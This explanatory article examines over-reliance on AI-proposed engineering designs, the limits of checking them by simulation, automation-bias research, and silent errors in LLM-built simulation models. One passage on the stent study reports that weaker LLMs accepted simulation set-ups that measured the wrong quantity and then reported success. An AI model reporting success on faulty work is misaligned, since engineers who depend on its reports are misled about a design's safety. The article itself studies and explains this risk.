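# Over-reliance on AI-proposed engineering designs and the limits of checking them by simulation

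## How AI design pipelines work and what a simulation can show

An AI design pipeline is a chain of software and people that turns a request for an engineered object into a design that somebody may build. An AI system proposes the design. A simulator, a program that computes how a design would behave under stated conditions, then calculates, for example, how far a beam would bend or how pure a distilled product would be. The results largely determine which proposals go forward. Engineers used simulators this way long before AI systems supplied the proposals. Many of the newer systems use a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots. AI systems have proposed designs for medical stents, chemical separation processes, circuits and, in one case, a floating wind platform.

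This changes the work left to people. *The Intelligent Workflow* (Grosser, 2025), which draws on a year of interviews with engineers, founders and researchers, describes a shift from drawing shapes towards setting constraints and judging the results. Engineers doing this work rely heavily on the simulator check, in which software simulates a candidate design (one that an AI system has proposed and nobody has yet accepted for use) and compares the results with set limits. How much weight a passed check deserves depends on all the steps that came before it.

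### Once round the loop

A stent is a small tubular scaffold that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the design of an existing magnesium stent. Magnesium tears easily, and when a balloon expands the stent, the metal strains most at the crowns, the bends in its zigzag struts. They asked the model to lower that strain without making the stent worse at its job.

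A request in words is too imprecise for a script to score, so the researchers wrote a specification, which states what the design must do, under which loads and conditions, and within which limits. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. The expanded stent had to keep an inner diameter of at least 21.249 mm, shorten by no more than 1.3605 mm and use no more than 229.19 mm³ of metal. The team set all of this before the first call to the LLM.

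GPT-6 Astra then wrote candidate designs as short files that could set about 1,650 values of the stent's geometry. It submitted up to three candidates per round, each with a prediction of the results. Every candidate first had to pass a gate, a check that stops the pipeline if the candidate fails. This gate enforced rules such as minimum widths and confirmed that the shape would build.

Next, software assembled the simulation model, which is the geometry, materials, loads, boundary conditions (how and where the part is held) and equations that the simulator receives for one case. The software divided each stent into about 37,000 small brick-shaped elements. The researchers specified the material law, the supports and the contact with the balloon themselves, and deliberately gave the LLM no control over them. In separate trials, weaker LLMs had accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong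 thing, and had then reported success. Such a fault is called a silent error, meaning that the run finishes and gives plausible but wrong results.

The commercial program Abaqus solved the equations for each candidate in about two hours, and a scoring script that contained no LLM compared the results with the limits. GPT-6 Astra then received the strains for each crown, analysed the full results with its own code and proposed the next round. After fourteen simulations in six rounds, the best design had lowered the score by 32%, from 0.1604 to 0.1085, and the LLM calls had cost US$19.44.

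The last step is human sign-off, which the stent has not reached. It is a research design that nobody has approved for patients. The closest it came was a check with a second model. Dirk Steglich, at the same research centre, ran one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs through his own, more detailed model of the whole deployment, including the crimping that the optimisation had left out. The design's improvement over the original, on the same measure of strain, fell from 25% in the optimisation to 14% in Steglich's model.

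Other branches of engineering divide the work differently. *Context is all you need* (Schäfer, Krinke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the chemical company BASF with two LLM agents, which are LLMs that act repeatedly through software tools. One agent plans the process. The other writes the simulation model for BASF's in-house simulator, adding one piece of equipment at a time. It runs the simulator, reads the error messages and tries again. The user's request can be as short as an instruction to separate a given stream without using a vacuum or exceeding 130 °C, and the user can ask for changes to the plan. In chip design, Evertiq's *Siemens, Nvidia advance self-verifying agentic AI workflows* (2026) reports agents that keep checking their decisions against physics-based engines, which are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output.

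Software can also write the specification. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a seven-stage pipeline in which a parser turns plain text into a structured specification, a validator checks it for physical consistency, and later stages build the shape, the mesh and the solver script. Because all stages read and write the same file format, an engineer can save a specification and rerun it, or insert a hand-written one at any stage to trace an error. Such systems are appealing because people also make mistakes when setting up simulations. *PDE-Agents* (2026), which presents another automated framework, lists creating geometry, setting boundary conditions and choosing solver parameters among the error-prone manual steps between an engineer's question and a finished simulation.

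### A bracket that passes

A much simpler part shows where errors can get in. Take a straight bar of 6061-T6, a common structural aluminium alloy, that sticks out 200 mm from a wall. Its section is 20 mm wide and 12 mm deep, and a load of 500 N, about the weight of 51 kg, presses down on the free end. The bending stress is greatest at the wall, on the top and bottom faces, where it equals

σ = FLc / I

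Here F is the load, L is the length and c is the distance from the middle of the section to its surface, 6 mm. I is the second moment of area, which measures how strongly the section's shape resists bending. For a rectangle it is the width times the cube of the depth, divided by 12, so 20 × 12³ / 12 = 2,880 mm⁴. The stress is 500 × 200 × 6 / 2,880, or about 208 megapascals (MPa). Handbooks list the yield strength of 6061-T6, the stress at which it starts to bend permanently, as about 276 MPa. The calculated stress is about a quarter below that limit, so the bracket passes.

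Suppose the customer had written "500 lb" and the LLM recorded 500 N. The real load is 2,224 N, for which the formula gives 927 MPa, more than three times the yield strength, so the bracket would fold. The simulator would still report 208 MPa and a pass, because it was given a load of 500 N. The error arose between the request and the specification, and no later step in the pipeline includes the original figure that would reveal it.

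A limit can also be left out at that point. The tip of this bracket sags by 6.7 mm, which may not matter for a flowerpot but would ruin a camera mount, and the design would pass any specification that doesn't limit deflection. Schäfer's group at BASF found a similar gap in an experiment. They replaced the names of chemicals with letters, so that the planning agent had to reason from thermodynamic behaviour alone, and asked it to separate water from 1,4-dioxane using one of two added substances. It picked the one that separates far more cleanly from water, and the simulation ran well. The substance was benzene, which causes cancer. Schäfer and colleagues point out that the agent could not take hazards into account. Published work also proposes benzene for this separation, so the choice was not a blunder, but neither the instructions nor the simulation accounted for toxicity.

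The next link is from the specification to the simulation model. Suppose the specification correctly states that the bracket sits on a vibrating machine and that its load reverses millions of times. Repeated loading can crack metal at stresses well below yield, a process called fatigue. The usual fatigue strength for 6061-T6 is about 97 MPa at some 500 million reversals. If the simulation model includes only a single steady load, it again gives a stress of 208 MPa, below the yield strength of 276 MPa, and the bracket passes. But the stress in the actual bracket alternates between plus and minus 208 MPa, more than twice what it can endure for that many reversals. To bring the stress down to 97 MPa, the bracket would need to be nearly 18 mm deep instead of 12, before any safety margin. Grosser lists fatigue among the hidden constraints that AI-generated designs can violate while satisfying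 the visible ones. This is based on interviews, so it shows what practitioners worry about, not how often it happens. The stent team knowingly made the same type of omission when they left load reversals, damage and crimping out of their model to get an answer in two hours.

A numerical solution can misstate the stress in the simulation model because the solver computes stress at particular points inside the elements. If the bracket's 12 mm depth has four layers of elements and stresses are read at their centres, the outermost reading comes from 4.5 mm off the middle instead of 6 mm, and is 156 MPa where the true value is 208 MPa. The verdict on this bracket is the same either way, but a bracket really stressed to 300 MPa would show 225 MPa and pass when it should fail.

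A simulation can still misrepresent the real part when the load is right, the equations are suitable and the mesh is fine. Suppose a workshop welds an alloy bracket to its base plate. The heat softens the alloy around the weld and can cut its yield strength by roughly half, right where the bending stress peaks. The bracket passes the simulated check because the simulator uses the handbook strength of unwelded metal.

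A pass therefore shows only that the design, as modelled and as solved, stays within these limits. The person who signs off usually sees a shorter statement, perhaps "208 MPa, limit 276 MPa, pass". Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow automated output and to discount, or not look for, evidence against it. It leads to errors of commission, in which people accept wrong automated advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An engineer who approves the bracket because of that short statement, with the customer's "500 lb" on the desk, makes the first kind of error. The second kind includes never thinking about vibration because no warning appeared.

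### Two meanings of "verification"

Simulation engineers call the tests of the later links verification and validation. Verification means showing that the solver has solved the chosen equations correctly. For the bracket, an engineer would refine the mesh until the stress stops changing and compare it with the hand formula. Validation means showing, by comparison with measurements, that the chosen equations describe the real system well enough for the intended use. That takes a real bracket, a real weight and strain gauges. Neither procedure would catch the misread load, so a model can pass both and still describe a different bracket from the one requested.

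In AI papers, "verification" mostly means checking what the AI system has produced, such as a design, whereas in simulation practice it means checking the solver's own answer. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 101 design tasks from nine engineering fields, in which programs such as circuit simulators and structural solvers check whether an LLM's design meets its requirements, and calls this "simulation-driven functional verification". When software is said to have "verified" a design by simulation, the simulation itself may therefore not have been verified.

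The meaning of "validation" shifts in the same way. The stent paper uses the word for the comparison with Steglich's model, an independently built reference model of the same system. Steglich's material law draws on laboratory tests of the alloy, and agreement between two separately built models is useful. But nobody measured a stent of the new design, and two models can share a wrong assumption.

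### What speaks for a deterministic simulator

A simulator is still a reasonable judge of designs because its results are repeatable. Two engineers who disagree about a candidate can rerun the same input and get the same stress, whereas two human reviewers or two LLM calls may give different answers. In the BASF work, for example, the agent's choice of column pressure varied somewhat from run to run. The simulator's repeatability holds only for identical input. When Starostina and colleagues made the struts of four designs a thousandth of a millimetre thinner and rebuilt them, the new meshes changed the scores by up to 0.003, so they treated any difference of 0.004 or less as noise.

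A simulator also puts numbers on a design's flaws, however well the accompanying text reads. In the stent loop, a candidate that failed to build, mesh or solve used up one of the fourteen simulations and received a score of 0.25, far worse than the original's. One design from the first round, with much longer struts, cut the strain by 15% but left the stent too narrow inside, so the script ruled it out. The BASF simulator corrected an overly optimistic estimate for a mixture of acetone and chloroform. The planning agent had assumed perfectly sharp separation in each column and expected to recycle about twice as much material as it fed in. The full simulation put the ratio above three, with one column needing 120 stages. An LLM asked to review the plan might have raised the same doubt, but it could not have supplied the simulated ratio.

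The stent team logged every message, tool call, result and cost, along with the rules fixed in advance and the date of and reason for each later change. With a similar log, an auditor could quickly find the bracket's misread load by comparing the "500 lb" in the request with the "500 N" in the specification.

This benefit depends on people keeping the records and letting others see them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed "AI scientists", systems that carry out research with little human direction, and examined what the makers of 24 of them had released. Code was available for 83%, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider needs to reproduce a run. Ding's team uses the term "verification gap" for the difference between finishing a task and letting others check the result. Most of the 24 systems do computational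 research rather than engineering design, so the percentages may not apply to design systems. But the stent study is also only partly open to checking, since its records are available on request and rerunning its simulations requires commercial licences.

### No proof checker for physics

Ding and colleagues also rank the ways of checking an AI system's output in eight tiers, by how hard it is to pass the check without being right. Proof assistants, programs such as Lean that mechanically check every step of a mathematical proof, rank first. Executable tests are second, and simulators share the third tier with physical instruments. Human expert judgment is sixth, and an LLM's opinion of its own work is last. This ranking supports letting a simulator decide whether a design is acceptable, as the survey finds the most credible engineering systems do. Simulators rank below proof assistants because,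 as the survey notes, a correct number can come from a wrong mechanism.

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) argue in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that AI agents can explore boldly in Lean because a proof is either valid or not, so failures stay detectable. Analyses in physics have no comparable check, since correctness there is "probabilistic, domain-specific, and often only assessable in hindsight". Simulation alone does not fill this gap. It supplies test cases with known answers, but those cases may not resemble real data.

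The objection concerns particle physics and cosmology, where researchers infer what they cannot observe directly from noisy signals. A bracket is easier to check. Its stress follows from a formula, and anyone who doubts the formula can hang weights on the bracket until it fails. The objection is weaker wherever a physical test is cheap and quick, but it mostly still applies to a stent that has to survive in an artery or a chemical plant that nobody can build twice.

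Ding's team observes that a proof assistant such as Lean cannot tell whether a formal statement faithfully expresses the claim that a mathematician had in mind, which is the same problem as the misread "500 lb" load in the bracket example. Once the statement is right, though, the checker settles whether the proof is valid, because a theorem involves no mesh and no physical weld. With a simulator, even a correct specification leaves open whether the simulation model is right, whether the numerical solution is accurate and whether the result matches reality. Getting the same result on every run answers none of these questions, just as the simulation with the misread load gives 208 MPa on the thousandth run as it did on the first. Only measurement can check the match with reality, and automated loops rarely include it. Of the nine systems in the survey that run a full research cycle by themselves,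 only CAMEO, a materials-discovery system from 2020 that predates the LLM agents, had its results confirmed by physical experiment within the loop.

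## Why people accept AI-proposed designs too readily

The engineer who signs off on a design is usually responsible for catching errors such as the bracket's misread load. Long before AI systems proposed designs, psychologists studied pilots and plant operators who had a similar job supervising automatic equipment. They found that the pilots and operators often missed faults that their instruments plainly showed.

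### How checking wears off

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is hard. Companies automate a task because a machine does it better than people, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Bainbridge noted that even a motivated person can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. The watcher also stops practising the task and slowly loses the skill needed to recognise a mistake. And if the task was given to a computer because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the person has no good way to tell whether its decision is right. An engineer reviewing a stent defined by about 1,650 numbers faces the same difficulty.

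Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured over-reliance on a computer aid in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task that required responding to events shown on gauges. Some students also had a computer aid that announced events and recommended actions, and it was nearly always right. Students with the aid made more errors of omission. When it failed to announce an event, they responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. They also made errors of commission, following the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time even though the gauges, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted them.

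People accept AI-proposed designs too readily partly because their attention is limited. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people neglect an automated system mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. An engineer who reviews AI-proposed brackets between meetings and a production problem is in that situation. The neglect is partly sensible, since time spent watching something that is nearly always right is mostly wasted. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in both experts and novices, and neither simple practice nor instructions eliminated it.

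Trust then grows with each correct output. The engineer may recalculate the first ten brackets by hand and find them all correct. By the fortieth, a glance at "208 MPa, limit 276 MPa, pass" seems enough. In earlier experiments by Parasuraman's group, people caught far fewer of an automated system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant than when it had varied. A long run of good brackets is evidence that the next one will be good too, but weak evidence about an unusual request, such as the first one specified in pounds.

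An engineer could also infer that a human colleague who does hard tasks well can do easy ones, since somebody who can redesign a stent will probably not confuse pounds with newtons. That inference is less safe with AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the abilities of general-purpose AI systems "jagged" in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed. In February 2026 the leading systems could answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics, yet they struggled to reason about physical space and to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The weak spots may have changed since then, but as long as some remain, an excellent result on one part of a job is weak evidence that the routine parts are correct.

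Parasuraman and Manzey also describe people who treat an automated aid as an authority that is better at analysis than they are. Others treat it as a colleague who shares the responsibility, and put in less effort, as members of a group often do. In engineering design this deference has some basis. GPT-6 Astra found a stent design with 32% less strain at the crowns. An engineer who disagrees with such a system about the shape of a strut may well be wrong, and rejecting its proposal on a hunch takes some confidence.

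A proper check also takes much longer than reading the word "pass". Comparing the customer's request with the specification, the simulation model and the mesh might take two hours for a simple bracket. If one proposal in fifty contains a serious error, the engineer spends about 100 hours for each error found and finds nothing in 49 checks out of 50.

Unlike the older aids, LLMs give a fluent explanation of why the design is good. For the bracket, the explanation might cover the stress calculation and the margin below yield, all correct for the load that the LLM recorded. A reader who looks for a gap in the reasoning will not find one, because the mistake is in the recorded load.

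*As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI system expresses, and that telling them whether their decisions were correct weakens this effect. Designers often have to wait a long time for such feedback. A bracket with a fatigue problem, for example, may take years to crack. Danny Oppenheimer, a co-author of the research described in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (2025), suggests that users may be less sceptical of a dubious answer than they should be when a chatbot states it confidently.

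Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most participants asked the AI once and accepted its answer with little checking, which the researcher Robin Welsch calls cognitive offloading. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* adds that the AI alone scored higher on average than the people who used it. Participants sometimes accepted wrong answers and sometimes overrode right ones.

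### Measuring reliance

Researchers need to distinguish the share of wrong advice that people accept from the share of correct advice that they reject. If an engineer reviews 80 sound designs and 20 flawed ones, and accepts 70 of the sound designs and 12 of the flawed ones, the engineer has accepted 60% of the wrong advice and rejected 12.5% of the correct advice.

Wrong advice accepted = 12 / 20 = 60%

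Correct advice rejected = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

The engineer accepted 82 of 100 designs from an AI system that is right 80% of the time, including 12 of the 20 flawed ones. You can't see this problem from the overall acceptance rate or the number of correct decisions. The engineer made 78 correct decisions (70 sound designs accepted and 8 flawed ones rejected). A colleague who approved everything without looking would have made 80, but would have let through all 20 flawed designs. That may not matter much for a flowerpot bracket, but for a stent, accepting a flawed design is usually far worse than rejecting a sound one.

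Agreeing with an AI system is different from relying on it. An engineer who would have drawn the same bracket anyway has not been influenced by the AI. Experimenters can distinguish agreement from reliance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Some people also favor this procedure as a safeguard against over-reliance.

### Trusses, chess and a vote

*Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) uses data from 100 mechanical engineering students at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. Each student worked on 30 trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in many bridges, and chose the change that would most improve each truss's strength-to-weight ratio. The students first chose a change alone, then saw an AI agent's suggestion and made a final choice. A good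 final choice earned 5 points and a bad one lost 5. For half of the students, the AI was right 80% of the time on the first 20 problems and 20% of the time on the last ten. For the other half, the less accurate AI came first.

The students found the task hard. Over the first 20 problems, their unaided choices averaged −36 points in one group and −34 in the other, on a scale from −100 to 100, which means about a third of their choices were good. A student with the 80% adviser would therefore have done well to accept nearly all of its advice, while a student with the 20% adviser would have done better alone.

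With the good adviser, neither the students' skill nor their confidence was related to how often they accepted its suggestions. With the bad adviser, students who rated themselves lower accepted more suggestions in every stretch of the experiment except problems 6 to 10. Their actual skill had no detectable relation to how many they accepted (a rank correlation of −0.04, where 0 means no relation). The link with low confidence is only a correlation, and the cause may run the other way, since taking bad advice and losing points could lower a student's confidence. Chong and colleagues also counted right and wrong accepted suggestions together, so their measure of reliance does not give the two error rates separately.

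Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* reports that students' confidence in themselves fell when the AI's accuracy changed after problem 20, whether the AI had become worse or better. The students seem to have had trouble telling from the feedback who was responsible for a result.

A related experiment with chess positions suggests how this could reinforce itself. *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that people's confidence in themselves, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they took its suggestions. People often blamed themselves when the AI's advice turned out badly. They then trusted their own judgement less, took more of the advice and got more bad results, which lowered their confidence again.

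The truss data do not clearly support extending this cycle to junior engineers. Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025), in *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, point out that when the same researchers analysed the truss task decision by decision, the relation reversed, and designers with lower self-confidence were less likely to accept a suggestion. The finding that people blame themselves for poor AI advice therefore rests on the chess data and may depend on the task.

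In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams* (2021), Zhang, Raina and colleagues gave design teams a deep learning system as an aid and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI helped low-performing teams before the change but hurt high-performing teams throughout. Nandy and colleagues draw a possible reason from this work: a team that starts to follow the AI's advice often stops exploring its own designs. A strong team loses more by this than a weak one, and it has fewer ideas to fall back on when the problem changes.

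The university's summary of its work on *Human & AI Hybrid Teams* describes the same kind of decline. On truss bridges, teams with AI were ahead of human-only teams at first, but later drew level or fell behind. The summary attributes this to cognitive overload and misplaced confidence, and describes an "illusion of success". It comes from the same research group and covers the same kind of task, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The timing still matters for anyone testing a design assistant, because a trial that ended early or kept the specification fixed would have made the AI look better than it turned out to be.

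AI assistance does not always narrow the search for designs. *When faced with increasing complexity* (Song, Soria Zurita and colleagues, 2021) compared people who designed drones with and without an AI aid. The designers with AI explored more widely, while those without it spent more effort on tuning parameters. The AI helped most with moderately complex objectives and less with highly complex ones.

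In all of these studies, people could reject the AI's proposals. In *How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), they could be outvoted. Each participant designed truss bridges with two AI teammates, and all three had an equal vote on every design move, so the participant's vote decided the matter only if the AI teammates disagreed. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You*, 175 undergraduate engineering students took part, each in 30 trials.

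A single AI teammate that was often wrong significantly lowered the team's performance, yet the students took being outvoted calmly. Psychology Today presents this as general emotional neutrality, but Hu and colleagues report only that the students showed no strong negative reaction when the decision turned out well. Psychology Today also reports that students became more confident in themselves after a poor AI outvoted them, and treats this as a dangerous blind spot. Their confidence could equally be justified, since a student who has watched the AI make bad moves has some reason to feel superior to it. The broader finding is more worrying. Changes in the students' confidence did not match whether the team's decision was better or worse than their own. Poor AI lowered people's confidence in the chess experiment and raised it in this one, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of how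 well the review is going.

### The top pick

The closest look at people going along with a design tool comes from Autodesk, which makes design software. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design*, Ataei, Matejka and colleagues (2025) watched ten people design a gear train for a wind turbine with GearFormer, an AI model that generates sequences of gears and shafts. All ten had at least three years of design experience, and two were gear train designers with more than ten years of industry CAD experience. They had ten minutes with each of two interfaces to find the cheapest design that met the requirements. One interface generated complete designs to choose from. The other, called Copilot, suggested options for one part at a time, ranked by probability.

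Some participants in Copilot mode accepted the first suggestion they got. One of them, who knew little about gears, said, "I am going to trust the AI". That could be sensible for a beginner, but one of the two experienced designers did the same. When the model then gave every placement the same probability, he became frustrated instead of falling back on his own experience, and said he was surprised that the tool didn't tell him which placement was best.

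The probability is easy to misread as a safety margin. It is the model's estimate of how likely a part is to come next, given the requirements and the parts already in place. The other experienced designer recognised this and said he had "zero confidence" that the gears could carry the torque, because the interface showed no load ratings. Another participant said that the model looks after the measures it covers and the human has to think about all the rest. Somebody who takes the top pick at every step leaves the rest unchecked.

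Only three of the ten participants met all the requirements with the complete-design interface, and one did with Copilot. Participants still rated their confidence in their designs at an average of 3.5 and 3.1 respectively, on a scale from 1 to 5. With ten people spending ten minutes on each interface, the study was too small and short to estimate how common it is to take the top pick. Ataei and colleagues also did not record how often the top pick was a bad one. Many participants sometimes rejected it because it seemed expensive or needlessly complicated. One of them was the experienced designer who had been taking the top pick, so one person's reliance can vary from step to step.

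### When engineers turn down good advice

The experiment by Nandy and colleagues gives both error rates, and they show a more complicated pattern than simple over-reliance. Ninety people, nearly all engineering students, chose between jet engine brackets shown in pairs. For each bracket they saw a 3D model, a picture of how it deformed under load in a simulation, and a graph of its mass and greatest displacement. Each pair came with a recommendation presented as coming from an optimisation model. The researchers had set these recommendations in advance so that, where one bracket was better, they were right 71% of the time, or about 15 right and 6 wrong per person. In the remaining nine or so pairs, the brackets were equally good overall and the recommendation was arbitrary.

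The first experiment had 33 participants and two objectives, low mass and low displacement. The second had 57 participants and added a third objective, manufacturing time. About half of those 57 participants also saw a similar design as an explanation of the recommendation. The table gives the medians.

| Experiment | Wrong advice accepted | Correct advice rejected | Arbitrary advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
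| Two objectives | 17% | 27% | 78% |
| Three objectives | 33% | 24% | 45% |
| Three objectives, with example | 17% | 27% | 44% |

With two objectives, people rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. They chose the better bracket 76% of the time, a little more often than the model did, and would have done better if they had followed more of its correct recommendations. Each person saw only about six wrong recommendations, so the difference between 17% and the 33% in the second row is a single bracket. Nandy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the explanation, but their explanation was a picture with a graph, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of a page of persuasive text.

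When the AI's recommendation was arbitrary, people choosing between brackets on two objectives agreed with it 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They agreed most when the brackets differed a lot, for example when one was much lighter and the other much stiffer, which made the trade-off hard to judge. This did no harm by the experiment's scoring, which rated both brackets equally good. In practice, an engineer's judgement should count most in these cases. When mass and stiffness favour neither bracket, the choice should depend on fatigue or ease of inspection, and a reviewer who lets the AI choose never considers them.

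This tendency disappeared when there were three objectives. Many participants said they had ranked the objectives by importance, which would have given them their own way to break a tie. But the second experiment also took place two years later, with different people and different brackets, so the third objective may not be the cause.

Participants probably also had good reasons to reject some of the "correct" advice. The researchers ranked brackets as if all objectives mattered equally, but participants who remembered that the part would hold up a jet engine often put strength first. Whenever this led them to choose a bracket other than the recommended one, the researchers counted the choice as a mistake.

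In *Ceci N'Est pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) found that looks can also put people off a good design. They asked 29 drone hobbyists and pilots and 127 engineering students, all at one American university, to pick the best drone for a job from 2, 8 or 16 options. The participants knew that a generative AI system had designed the drones and that the researchers had tested them in a simulator. For each problem, they chose once from interactive 3D renderings, once from tables and charts of performance figures, and once from both together.

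In the two-option problem, the odd-looking option performed better. The numbers below show how many people chose it, calculated from the statistics Xu and colleagues published.

| What participants saw | Hobbyists (of 29) | Students (of 127) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance figures only | 27 | 124 |
| Figures and rendering | 17 | 84 |
| Rendering only | 4 | 13 |

Nearly everyone could read the figures, but also seeing a picture led about a third of them to choose the drone with the worse figures. Across the problems, people favoured symmetrical drones with all their propellers in one plane. One student conceded that a design had the best figures but added, "I don't think it would actually work in real life." Another guessed that a strange shape might have some unusual advantage, and relied on the figures.

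People also did worse with more options. In the 16-option problem, only 66 of the 156 participants picked the best drone from the figures alone. Some drop is inevitable, since a guess succeeds half the time with two options and about 6% of the time with sixteen. The problems also had different requirements, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the number of options independently. Still, comparing sixteen drones on several measures at once is hard, and a generative system can easily produce hundreds.

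Whether these participants made a mistake depends on how far the score can be trusted. It gave equal weight to hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost, all calculated by the simulator, and the researchers chose this scoring method after collecting the data. One of the briefs asked for a drone that could monitor wildfires and fly steadily in a crosswind, but none of the figures shown to the participants measured that steadiness. A participant who rejected a drone because of worries about its shape was trying to meet the brief, even if the score counted the choice as wrong. Xu and colleagues allow for this explanation as well as the possibility that people are biased towards familiar shapes. Only a flight test could show which drones were rightly rejected.

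Looking for odd shapes is a poor way to catch an error like the misread load, because that bracket looks just like one that works. A reviewer who judges by appearance may approve a design that will fail because it looks familiar, or reject a sound one because it doesn't.

### Weaker advisers and younger engineers

The AI advisers in the truss and drone experiments of 2021 and 2022 were purpose-built for one narrow kind of problem and were far weaker than the systems now available. In several of the studies, the researchers also fixed how often the advice was right, which made the experiments cleaner but gave the AI's errors an artificial pattern. A person can judge a suggested truss move in a minute or so. Judging a complete design such as GPT-6 Astra's stent, along with the reasoning behind it, takes much longer, and people are presumably more tempted to skip the work.

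Nandy and colleagues suspect that 71% accuracy was near the level at which people start to lose trust, and that a more accurate model would lead people to reject less good advice but also to follow more of its arbitrary choices. The net effect may still be fewer bad designs. Suppose an AI system gets 20 designs in 100 wrong and reviewers accept 30% of those, so that 6 flawed designs get through. If a better system gets only 2 wrong and complacent reviewers accept 90% of them, fewer than 2 get through. The products are safer even though the reviewers catch a much smaller share of the flawed designs. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the remaining errors are, and a strong system's errors may be harder to spot than a weak system's.

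The participants were also unlike the people who sign off real designs. The bracket, truss, bridge, gear and drone studies that give participant numbers had 531 participants in total, most of them students. The bracket study included five working professionals. Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives no reason to think that expertise protects people from over-reliance, and the case of the experienced gear designer is consistent with that. But Nandy and colleagues cite forecasting experiments in which experts did worse than non-experts because they discounted an algorithm's advice. A senior engineer might therefore trust an AI's proposal too much or too little. No participant faced the pressures of a practising engineer, such as legal responsibility for the part, a deadline and a manager who wants the design released.

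None of these experiments paired practising engineers with a current LLM agent on designs that somebody would build. Such a study would be hard to run, partly because the agents have become good enough that engineers would see few errors to accept or reject. If a system errs on two designs in 100, engineers would need to complete about 1,000 careful reviews for researchers to see how they handle 20 errors. Researchers could instead plant errors, but the result would then depend on whether the planted errors resemble the system's real ones.

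## Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

The bracket with the misread load passed its check because the simulator solved a different problem from the customer's. In 2026 several research groups measured how often LLMs make this kind of error when they set up simulations of heat flow, mechanics, the motion of atoms and factory production. Every group found faulty models that ran without an error message.

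### From request to input file

A simulator reads its simulation model and solver settings from an input file, or deck, with a fixed format. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe how their system writes decks for GEOS, an open-source simulator of fluids and rock deep underground. They use GEOS to study carbon dioxide (CO₂) storage.

An LLM first extracts the figures in the request, such as the injection rate and duration. The system then searches for documentation and existing decks that resemble the problem, and adds them to the LLM's instructions. This material is needed because GEOS decks can contain about 275 types of element with nearly 3,000 attributes, and the permitted elements and attributes change between releases. Ordinary code builds the parts of the deck that the team has written rules for, and the LLM writes the rest. Before GEOS runs,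 more code converts units, assigns a material to each rock layer and compares the deck with the simulator's schema, the formal list of what a deck may contain.

The schema comparison catches a misspelled element but not a wrong injection rate, because 10 kg per second is as acceptable an entry as 2. The solver doesn't catch it either. A run usually fails if a bracket has no supports, because nothing holds the part in place. But if every entry is present and one is wrong, the equations still have a solution and the solver finds it. Abaqus, the solver in the stent study, does not track units, so it accepts a length in metres among lengths in millimetres. Some missing entries also produce no error message. In a finite-element heat simulation, a surface with no stated condition is treated as perfectly insulated, so if an LLM omits the cooling on a surface, the simulated part runs too hot.

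Taverniers and colleagues used two CO₂ flow problems to test whether well-formed decks were also correct. Without documentation and examples, 5 of 20 decks matched the schema. With them, all 20 did, but none led to an acceptable simulation. Even after code tidied up the decks, the starting state of the rock or the well settings did not match the request. Once code calculated these as well, all 20 attempts passed. The team wrote its rules for problems of this kind, so this result may not hold for requests the rules don't cover.

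### Benign, loud and silent errors

Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, sort errors by how harmful they are and how easy they are to notice. Their example comes from molecular dynamics, in which a program repeatedly calculates the forces on atoms and moves every atom a tiny step forward in time. In the example, a user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds (fs), or two millionths of a billionth of a second.

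If the agent sets a time step of 1 fs instead of 2 fs, the error is benign, because the simulation needs twice as many steps but the result is still sound. A step of 10 fs is a loud error, because the simulation crashes at once. A step of 3 fs is a silent error, because the simulation runs to the end and produces plausible data, but the thermodynamics are wrong. The 10 fs error is the largest, but it does less harm than the 3 fs error because nobody can miss it.

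The silent errors the group found in practice were less obvious than a wrong time step. Their LLM agent wrote scripts for LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program. One task was to measure how far lithium ions diffuse through a liquid electrolyte. The liquid as a whole can drift, and the calculation has to subtract that drift. LAMMPS has an option that seems to do this, but it subtracts the average motion of the selected atoms, here only the lithium ions, rather than that of the whole liquid. The agent wrote 100 scripts with only a documentation search to help it. None had syntax errors, but 99 used this option. When the researchers added a second LLM that marked the relevant passages of the manual, 66% of the scripts were correct.

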